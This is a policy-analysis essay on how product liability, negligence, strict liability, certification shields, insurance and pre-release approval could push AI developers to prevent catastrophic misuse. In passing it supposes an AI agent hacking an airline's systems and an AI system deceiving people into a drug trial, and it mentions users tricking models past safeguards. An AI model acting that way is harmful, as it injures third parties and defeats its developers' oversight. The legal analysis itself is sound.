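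Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of a safety update, while the product is still under their control. The law is therefore stricter in this respect for hosted models, which remain under the company's control. A company that learns of a way around its model's safeguards in March and fixes it in June could be liable for a resulting injury in May.

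### Proposals in Congress

The closest American counterpart to the directive is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. To prove careless design, they would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

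This would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. The victims of the Florida shooting would still face their hardest task, showing that a different design would have stopped the gunman.

Three newer bills concentrate on what happens before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over how much the government would do itself:

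- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but would rely on independent organisations to test it.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers, and it would set no binding federal safety standards.

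All three apply design-level standards. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest because it would not let developers choose their own acceptable level of risk, which SB 53 allows. It would also be the slowest to take full effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait", and a model could go through several generations in that time.

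The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule seems aimed at cases such as an AI agent that breaks into an airline's computers after a customer asks it to find cheap flights. It fits misuse much less naturally. When a chatbot helps a poisoner who asked for help, the user intended the chatbot's action but the developer did not, so Congress would need to say whose intention counts.

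### Whether certified developers should be immune from suits over misuse

Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead limit certain developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by their customers' misuse. The government would supervise the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that was too lenient.

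If the coding tutor's maker were certified, the owner of the wallet could sue the thief but not the maker. This would hold even if she could prove that a cheap filter would have caught the thief, unless the standards had required the filter and the maker had lost its certificate for leaving it out.

The argument for certification is that tort law is unpredictable. After a disaster, juries in fifty states would decide in hindsight what a careful developer should have done. A developer cannot easily prepare for that, except by withholding abilities that might come up in a lawsuit. With a certificate, it would know in advance what is enough. Experts on biology or computer security can also write a better rule about testing than jurors can, and revise it every few months.

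Supporters can add that victims would give up less than it appears. Courts have often refused to hold suppliers responsible for their customers' crimes, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for most of the damage anyway. Congress made a similar bargain in the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security approves anti-terrorism products and their sellers receive limits on liability if an attack occurs. Those sellers must carry insurance, however, so victims have something to claim.

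But a shield also removes a developer's reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer gets its certificate in January and learns in March that a simple trick makes its model explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Under negligence law, ignoring this could ruin the developer. With the shield, it would have to worry only about its certifier, which might not know about the trick. A standard cannot cover every such trick in advance, and the developer is usually the first to discover one.

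If developers can choose among private certifiers, each certifier also has a reason to be a little more lenient than its rivals, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage bonds before 2008. Ball answers that the government can revoke a certifier's licence. This threat is credible against a small certifier but less so against one that has certified most of the industry, since revocation could expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

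In a letter to senators, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) object to leaving safety rules to the industry. They ask for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, but do not discuss liability shields. Ball's scheme would be voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out, though it would then keep its full liability.

Lawsuits also uncover facts. Because victims sued and a judge declined to seal the papers, the public learned how often ChatGPT had refused the Tumbler Ridge killer's requests. A liability shield that ended such cases at the start would keep evidence like this inside the company. The 2005 law protecting gun makers is another reason for caution, because Congress has left it in place for two decades while ideas about preventing gun crime have changed.

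According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the order stands, developers would face audits without getting anything in return, so the public would gain less from offering immunity to those who submit to inspection. But the order rests on the administration's policy, and a later president could drop it. Immunity written into a statute would give companies a lasting reason to take part.

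A weaker form of protection would keep most of the advantages. Certification could create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could defeat by showing that the developer had hidden test results, ignored a danger discovered later or broken the certifier's rules. Developers would have some assurance that they would not be liable for ordinary crimes they could not have stopped, and they would have to keep looking for new dangers after certification. Lawyers would argue in every large case over whether the presumption applied, so developers would get less certainty than Ball wants.

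## Which standard makes developers prevent catastrophic misuse

Immunity from lawsuits weakens safety only if the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful. That depends on what a precaution costs and how much of the harm the developer would have to pay for if it skipped the precaution. Three examples with invented figures show how far a developer's interests can differ from society's.

### Harm that a developer can pay for

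Suppose criminals use a hosted AI model in ten serious crimes a year, each doing $10 million of damage. For $40 million a year, the developer could monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and only one such crime a year would then succeed. The monitoring would prevent $90 million of harm a year, more than twice its cost.

A developer that must pay for all foreseeable misuse will buy the monitoring, because it would otherwise owe the $90 million. Under a rule that requires intent, like the one in *Cox*, the developer owes nothing with or without monitoring, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

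Now suppose the law uses an output-level standard, and only a third of the harm comes from forbidden answers because most of the criminals get what they need from permitted ones. Monitoring would reduce the developer's liability from about $33 million to about $3 million. Monitoring costs more than the $30 million this would save, so the developer wouldn't do it. It would pay $5 million for a filter that blocked the forbidden answers, but two-thirds of the harm would continue.

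The result also depends on how many victims can prove their claims. If they can trace only 40% of the harm to the developer, monitoring saves the developer $36 million, and it again chooses not to monitor. Harm done with a downloaded model would be harder still to trace, so the developer of an open-weight model has even less to gain from spending money on safety before release.

### A disaster larger than the company

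Suppose instead that the $40 million safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a single $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm again falls from $100 million a year to $10 million, so society saves the same $90 million.

The developer is worth only $10 billion, so it cannot lose more than that. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts its expected loss from $10 million a year to $1 million, saving $9 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so the safeguard cuts its expected loss to zero, saving $10 million. Both savings are far below the safeguard's $40 million cost, so the developer declines it.

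| Rule | Developer's saving, ten $10 million harms | Developer's saving, one $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for intended misuse | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for forbidden answers, if a third of the harm involves one | $30 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability for all foreseeable misuse | $90 million | $9 million |
| Negligence | $100 million | $10 million |
| A duty that inspectors check before release | The expected penalty | The expected penalty |

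In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) analysed how liability affects people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his model, the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it takes too little care. It may also take on an activity it should have avoided. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

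In the disaster example, strict liability would lead a developer to buy the safeguard if the company were worth at least $44 billion. Under negligence, the threshold would be $40 billion. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, but much of their value is expected future profits, which might vanish after a disaster. A pandemic could also cost trillions of dollars.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Ramakrishnan relies heavily on this point. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between a release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer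 release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful. He adds that the company's lawyers could then tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin, which they could not argue under strict liability.

Other economists dispute this advantage. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if precautions cost money, as they mostly do for an AI company. One reason is that money a company has already spent on safety cannot be lost in a lawsuit. In the disaster example, that effect is worth only about $4,000 a year. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also challenge the usual view that insolvency matters less under negligence. The $10 million figure for negligence assumes that a careless developer pays for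 every disaster. If courts could identify and excuse the one disaster in ten that the safeguard would not have stopped, the safeguard would save the developer $9 million under either rule.

Negligence is therefore better by at most $1 million a year in this example, while both rules leave a gap of about $30 million. For a disaster this large, the choice between them matters much less than finding a penalty the developer can pay.

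A legislature could require the safeguard and send inspectors to check for it before release. It could then penalize a company without waiting for a disaster, while the company still has the money to pay. If inspectors detect a missing safeguard half the time, a $100 million fine makes the expected penalty $50 million, so the developer buys the safeguard if it costs less than that. Delaying the release can have the same effect, since a two-month delay costs $100 million in revenue if the model would have earned $600 million a year.

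Liability can make a developer less careful after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a ruinous judgment may gamble, because only a huge profit could save it and it has little left to lose. An AI developer in that position might rush out a more powerful model.

### Answers worth more to users than to the developer

A third example shows the danger of making developers pay for too much. Suppose a model gives a million users one answer each about computer security. Each user values the answer at $2 and pays the developer 10 cents for it, and providing it costs almost nothing. One user commits a crime with the help of his answer and causes $500,000 of harm.

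The answers are worth $2 million and the crime costs $500,000, so society gains $1.5 million if the model answers. Under strict liability, the developer earns $100,000 and pays $500,000, so it loses $400,000 and trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a jury that weighs the benefits properly would find answering reasonable, so the developer owes nothing and lets the model keep answering.

A developer could avoid the loss by charging another 50 cents an answer, and each answer would still be worth more to users than they paid for it. But it cannot easily charge more to people who use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee, and it may lose customers to a foreign rival that no American court can reach. It earns nothing directly from an open-weight model that it gives away. Some benefits also go to people who are not its customers, such as the patients of a doctor who uses the model.

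These are external benefits, and they are central to Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability. He gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If a developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for patients. He also thinks the developer would avoid whole markets, for instance by selling to businesses but not to members of the public, some of whom have mental-health problems.

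Vaccines provide some evidence for this. Their makers do not receive most of the benefit of preventing an epidemic, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some of them from the market. According to research he cites, a law that shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits revived vaccine research and brought new vaccines into use. AI companies may be better able to bear liability, since their products have many profitable uses.

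Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep strict liability and pay a subsidy for the external benefits. In the example, any subsidy over 40 cents an answer would be enough. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees and calls permission to impose risks on others a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". He notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on direct AI subsidies.

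Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular answer. With a $10 million research grant, the developer still saves $400,000 by refusing the security questions. The government would need to subsidise particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, which would take expertise it doesn't have. This reply is convincing for a general-purpose model, because nobody could set a separate rate for each of the thousands of subjects it covers.

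External benefits are a much weaker argument when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose a million detailed answers about altering viruses are also worth $2 each, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, against benefits of $2 million. Even a developer that could lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth would refuse to provide the answers, because its expected loss would be $100 million, against $100,000 in revenue. A judgment-proof developer can therefore have good reason to withhold an answer that earns it little, even if it has no reason to buy an expensive safeguard. If a few of the answers would help develop a vaccine, the developer could still offer them to verified laboratories.

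### Weil's case for strict liability

Developers create risks for people who have no say in them, and Weil wants developers to bear the cost. He trusts them more than courts or regulators to judge which precautions are worth taking. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that few jurors understand.

He also argues that negligence gives developers little reason to invent better precautions, because the law requires only those already established. In the first example, one crime a year still succeeds after the developer starts monitoring accounts, and it causes $10 million of harm. The developer owes nothing for that harm under negligence, but under strict liability it would spend up to $10 million a year on a new technique that prevented that crime too.

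Another argument is that negligence does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the shop because it is prettier. However carefully he drives, the extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would call his choice negligent. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives similar examples, such as driving a large car when a small one would do, or keeping a rottweiler instead of a poodle. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks AI has the same problem. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a victim cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

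Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. These cases count against the claim that negligence law can never condemn an activity as a whole. They apply less well to a chatbot that is useful to millions of people and very dangerous in the hands of a few, because it is plainly not too harmful for anyone to use.

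Weil also worries that victims of a badly tested model could not show that better testing would have saved them. Ramakrishnan has a good answer, because *Zuchowicz* is not the only case in which a court relaxed the proof of causation. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain did not search. The court let the claim succeed although no one could prove that a search would have found the sailor alive.

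### Punishing near misses

Weil recognises that strict liability alone would not solve the problem of a disaster whose damages exceed what the company could pay. He therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would then receive $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

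In a similar case of misuse, an attacker might use a model to help make a pathogen that infects only ten people before dying out. Suppose that, in the disaster example, a near miss like this happens once in 50 years on average, and the $40 million safeguard would make it ten times rarer. Punitive damages of $5 billion for each near miss would cover the expected harm of $100 million a year. The safeguard would save the developer $90 million a year in damages, so the developer would buy it.

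The scheme fails if near misses happen only once in 500 years. Even if the court took the developer's entire $10 billion each time, the safeguard would save the developer only $18 million a year in punitive damages. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if there are few warnings, and that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He would limit punitive damages to cases where the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

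Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the actual damages. The award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the actual harm. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and questions whether they would send developers a clear enough signal. Weil thinks state courts could change the rules themselves, though he would prefer legislators to announce them in advance. He discusses paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

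The hardest part would be estimating the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. In the drug-trial example, a jury that put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate with less information, since they act before anything has gone wrong. That is true, but an unsure regulator can order another test, while a jury has to choose a number. Some near misses would also produce no lawsuit. If police arrest an attacker before he releases anything, the developer may learn a lot about its model, but nobody has an injury to sue over.

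### Abnormally dangerous capabilities

A compromise would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. The negligence rule would still cover answers to ordinary questions about security or medicine, so strict liability wouldn't threaten the million useful answers in the third example.

Judges would probably not adopt this compromise on their own. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting with dynamite qualifies, but selling it generally doesn't, because courts distinguish people who use dangerous things from those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be "inherent in the activity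 itself" and not come from misuse. A developer whose customer builds a weapon with its tool would likewise argue that the danger came from misuse.

The requirement that an activity be uncommon would also become harder to meet over time. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models today, but those models' abilities soon spread to others. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of his company's models within a year and a half. Under the current test, the case for strict liability weakens as more developers release models with a dangerous ability. Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement because it exempts common activities such as hunting, construction and piping natural gas, however dangerous they are.

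Legislators could ignore these obstacles and list the capabilities themselves. But Ramakrishnan objects that they would have to decide at what point a capability becomes abnormally dangerous, on a range from finding a simple software flaw to attacking a power grid. He thinks they could decide this only by weighing risks against benefits, as a negligence jury already does. He adds that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities may one day help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would ignore that benefit.

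The objection about drawing lines is overstated. Legislators routinely draw imperfect lines, and a developer would benefit from knowing before release which abilities fall under the stricter rule. The point about defenders is a good reason to leave most hacking abilities off the list. It applies much less to the ability to make pathogens, because defenders cannot patch the human body as they can software.

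Even so, the compromise would matter mainly for harm that a developer can afford to pay for. If a model from a developer worth $10 billion enables a $5 billion attack, strict liability lets the victims recover without proving carelessness. If the attack costs $100 billion, the developer still saves only $9 million a year by buying the $40 million safeguard.

### Users who get around the safeguards

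In many suits over catastrophic misuse, the developer will argue that the user broke the chain of causation by tricking the model or removing its safeguards. That defence should usually fail if the trick was well known, because developers pay testers to look for such tricks and can hardly call them unforeseeable.

Accepting the defence would also give developers the wrong incentive. Suppose that eight of the ten criminals in the first example had to trick the model. If that excused the developer from liability for their crimes, it would owe only $20 million a year. Monitoring would then save it only $18 million, so it would choose not to monitor. It might even prefer a weak filter to none, because everyone who got past the filter would count as having evaded a safeguard.

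Holding a developer liable for every successful attack would amount to strict liability, since testers have found weaknesses in every system they have examined. Under negligence, a jury could consider how much skill and time the attack took and whether the developer already knew of it. An attack that a teenager copied from a public forum would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than one that took a team of experts six months.

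The developer has a better defence when another organisation changes the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose who receives them. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of an open model to build a biological weapon, but not if rivals learned from the model, competition intensified and another company then released something dangerous.

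Courts can also divide responsibility. *Operational Agency* proposes a diagram of how developers, companies that retrain or deploy a model, and users each contributed to the harm, which would help a jury assign their shares. This is fair, but it can weaken deterrence because in some states each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury assigns 80% of the blame for each crime to a criminal who has no money, the developer pays 20% and monitoring again saves it only $18 million. For intentional crimes that a safeguard was supposed to prevent, it would be better to make the developer pay the whole amount and let it try to recover the criminal's share.

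Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also proposes punishing users who knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. Someone planning mass murder is unlikely to fear a lesser charge, but the offence might let police intervene before that person commits any other crime. It would need an exception for safety researchers, who bypass guardrails as part of their work. Krook further proposes strict criminal liability for developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. A fine imposed after a disaster would have the same limit as damages.

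### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities creates records that a victim's lawyer can use. These records may show that the model was able to cause the harm and that the company knew it, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares AI companies to makers of toxic chemicals, who have sometimes had good financial reasons not to study their products. Regulators can require chemical makers to run tests. He is more worried about AI because the public depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

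Under strict liability, victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, so a record of it would hurt the developer less. Ramakrishnan does not think this would help much. Juries would still award more when they saw evidence of bad conduct, and a developer that pays whether or not it was careful would have an even stronger reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm. Publishing the model's weights would let it avoid such evidence, whereas under negligence the decision to publish might itself count against it.

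Weil argues that strict liability would encourage research into safety, but it might also lead developers to publish less of that research. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes wants to know how to prevent that harm, but does not want to help anybody prove that its model was responsible.

Lawsuits bring out some of this information, because the victim's lawyers in a negligence suit have to investigate what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. He also cites several studies which found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. But the information comes out only after somebody has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

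He suggests that legislators increase damages if a developer failed to investigate a harm, did not employ independent evaluators, or left out a precaution that a comparable company used. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors and senior managers could be personally liable too.

Personal liability could work better than the amount at stake suggests. A chief executive with $500 million of his own at risk could not pay for a $100 billion disaster either, and the safeguard in the second example would reduce his expected loss by only $450,000 a year. But other shareholders would bear most of the safeguard's $40 million cost, so he might well approve it. However, he might also spend the company's money on useless precautions that looked good in court, and able people might refuse the job.

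### What insurance adds

A developer could insure against harm that it cannot afford to compensate, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The developer in the disaster example would pay at least $100 million a year for full cover, to avoid its own expected loss of only $10 million.

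If the law required full cover and the insurer could check for the safeguard, installing it would cut the developer's premium from about $100 million to $10 million. The developer would buy the safeguard to save that $90 million. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and the developer would have less reason to install the safeguard than if it had no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction and warns that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when they ought to be in it.

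Full cover for a $100 billion disaster may not be available. If insurance paid the first $20 billion and the developer then lost its own $10 billion, the safeguard would save the insurer and developer a combined $27 million a year, which is still less than it costs. The safeguard would be worthwhile for them only if the insurance covered about $34 billion.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, has written two papers in favour of compulsory insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he recommends the American approach to nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and near misses, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Weil rejects a limit because the public would bear the rest of the loss. He also points out that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to do this for AI of any level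 of ability. He would instead require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could not find an insurer or enough capital could not release the model.

Insurance can make customers less careful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than this causes. Some insurers have inspected companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that a broad insurance requirement for AI would do little good. He would prefer to require only a few large developers to insure, and only against catastrophic risks, through a single specialised insurer that they would ideally own together. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help to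 pay for their disasters. The developers might also agree to be lenient with one another, so the government would still have to supervise the insurer.

The best evidence comes from pollution studies cited by Trout, which found both the judgment-proof effect and benefits from compulsory insurance. They suggest that companies take more care when they can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy.

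The studies are weaker evidence that insurers could manage the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic. Many kinds of pollution are common and have fairly predictable costs, and an inspector can often see a leak. An insurer of AI models would have no history of claims to learn from and would depend on the developers for most of its information. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, as it already partly is for terrorism and nuclear accidents. This would help compensate victims, but it would improve safety only if the government charged careless developers more.

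### What approval before release adds

An approval rule requires inspectors who can recognise an unsafe model, but not a history of disasters or a company rich enough to pay for one. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He changed his mind as they began to emerge and, despite his defence of negligence, now thinks that independent experts or officials must have the legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce their risks.

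Weil doubts that regulators can do this well. They know less about the models than the developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. A fixed list of precautions also gives nobody a reason to find better ones. He blames such rules for almost stopping the growth of nuclear power in the United States, although it has proved much safer than coal.

His criticism is strongest against rules that specify a particular technique. Regulators could instead require a developer to show that outside testers, given a set amount of time and money, failed to get dangerous help from the model. The developer could pass with any safeguard that worked, including one it had just invented. The test would not reveal every weakness, but it would catch a developer that had installed no serious safeguard, which is what the developer in the disaster example would otherwise do.

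Approval also delays the benefits of a new model. Suppose a developer releases one new model a year, users ask it five million questions a day, and each answer is worth 20 cents more than the old model's. Each day of delay then costs users $1 million. A 60-day review would cost $60 million, and adding the $40 million safeguard brings the total to $100 million, more than the $90 million of expected harm prevented. With a 30-day review, the total would be $70 million, less than the harm prevented. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the probabilities were the same, the safeguard and the 60-day review together would prevent expected harm worth nine times their cost.

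A review before release cannot deal with tricks that users discover later, and it is the last chance to act on an open-weight model. For a hosted model, approval could require continued monitoring and let the regulator suspend access if the developer ignored a serious weakness. Liability would still be useful alongside approval for frequent, smaller crimes whose damages the developer can afford to pay, because lawsuits give the developer a reason to fix problems that the inspectors missed.
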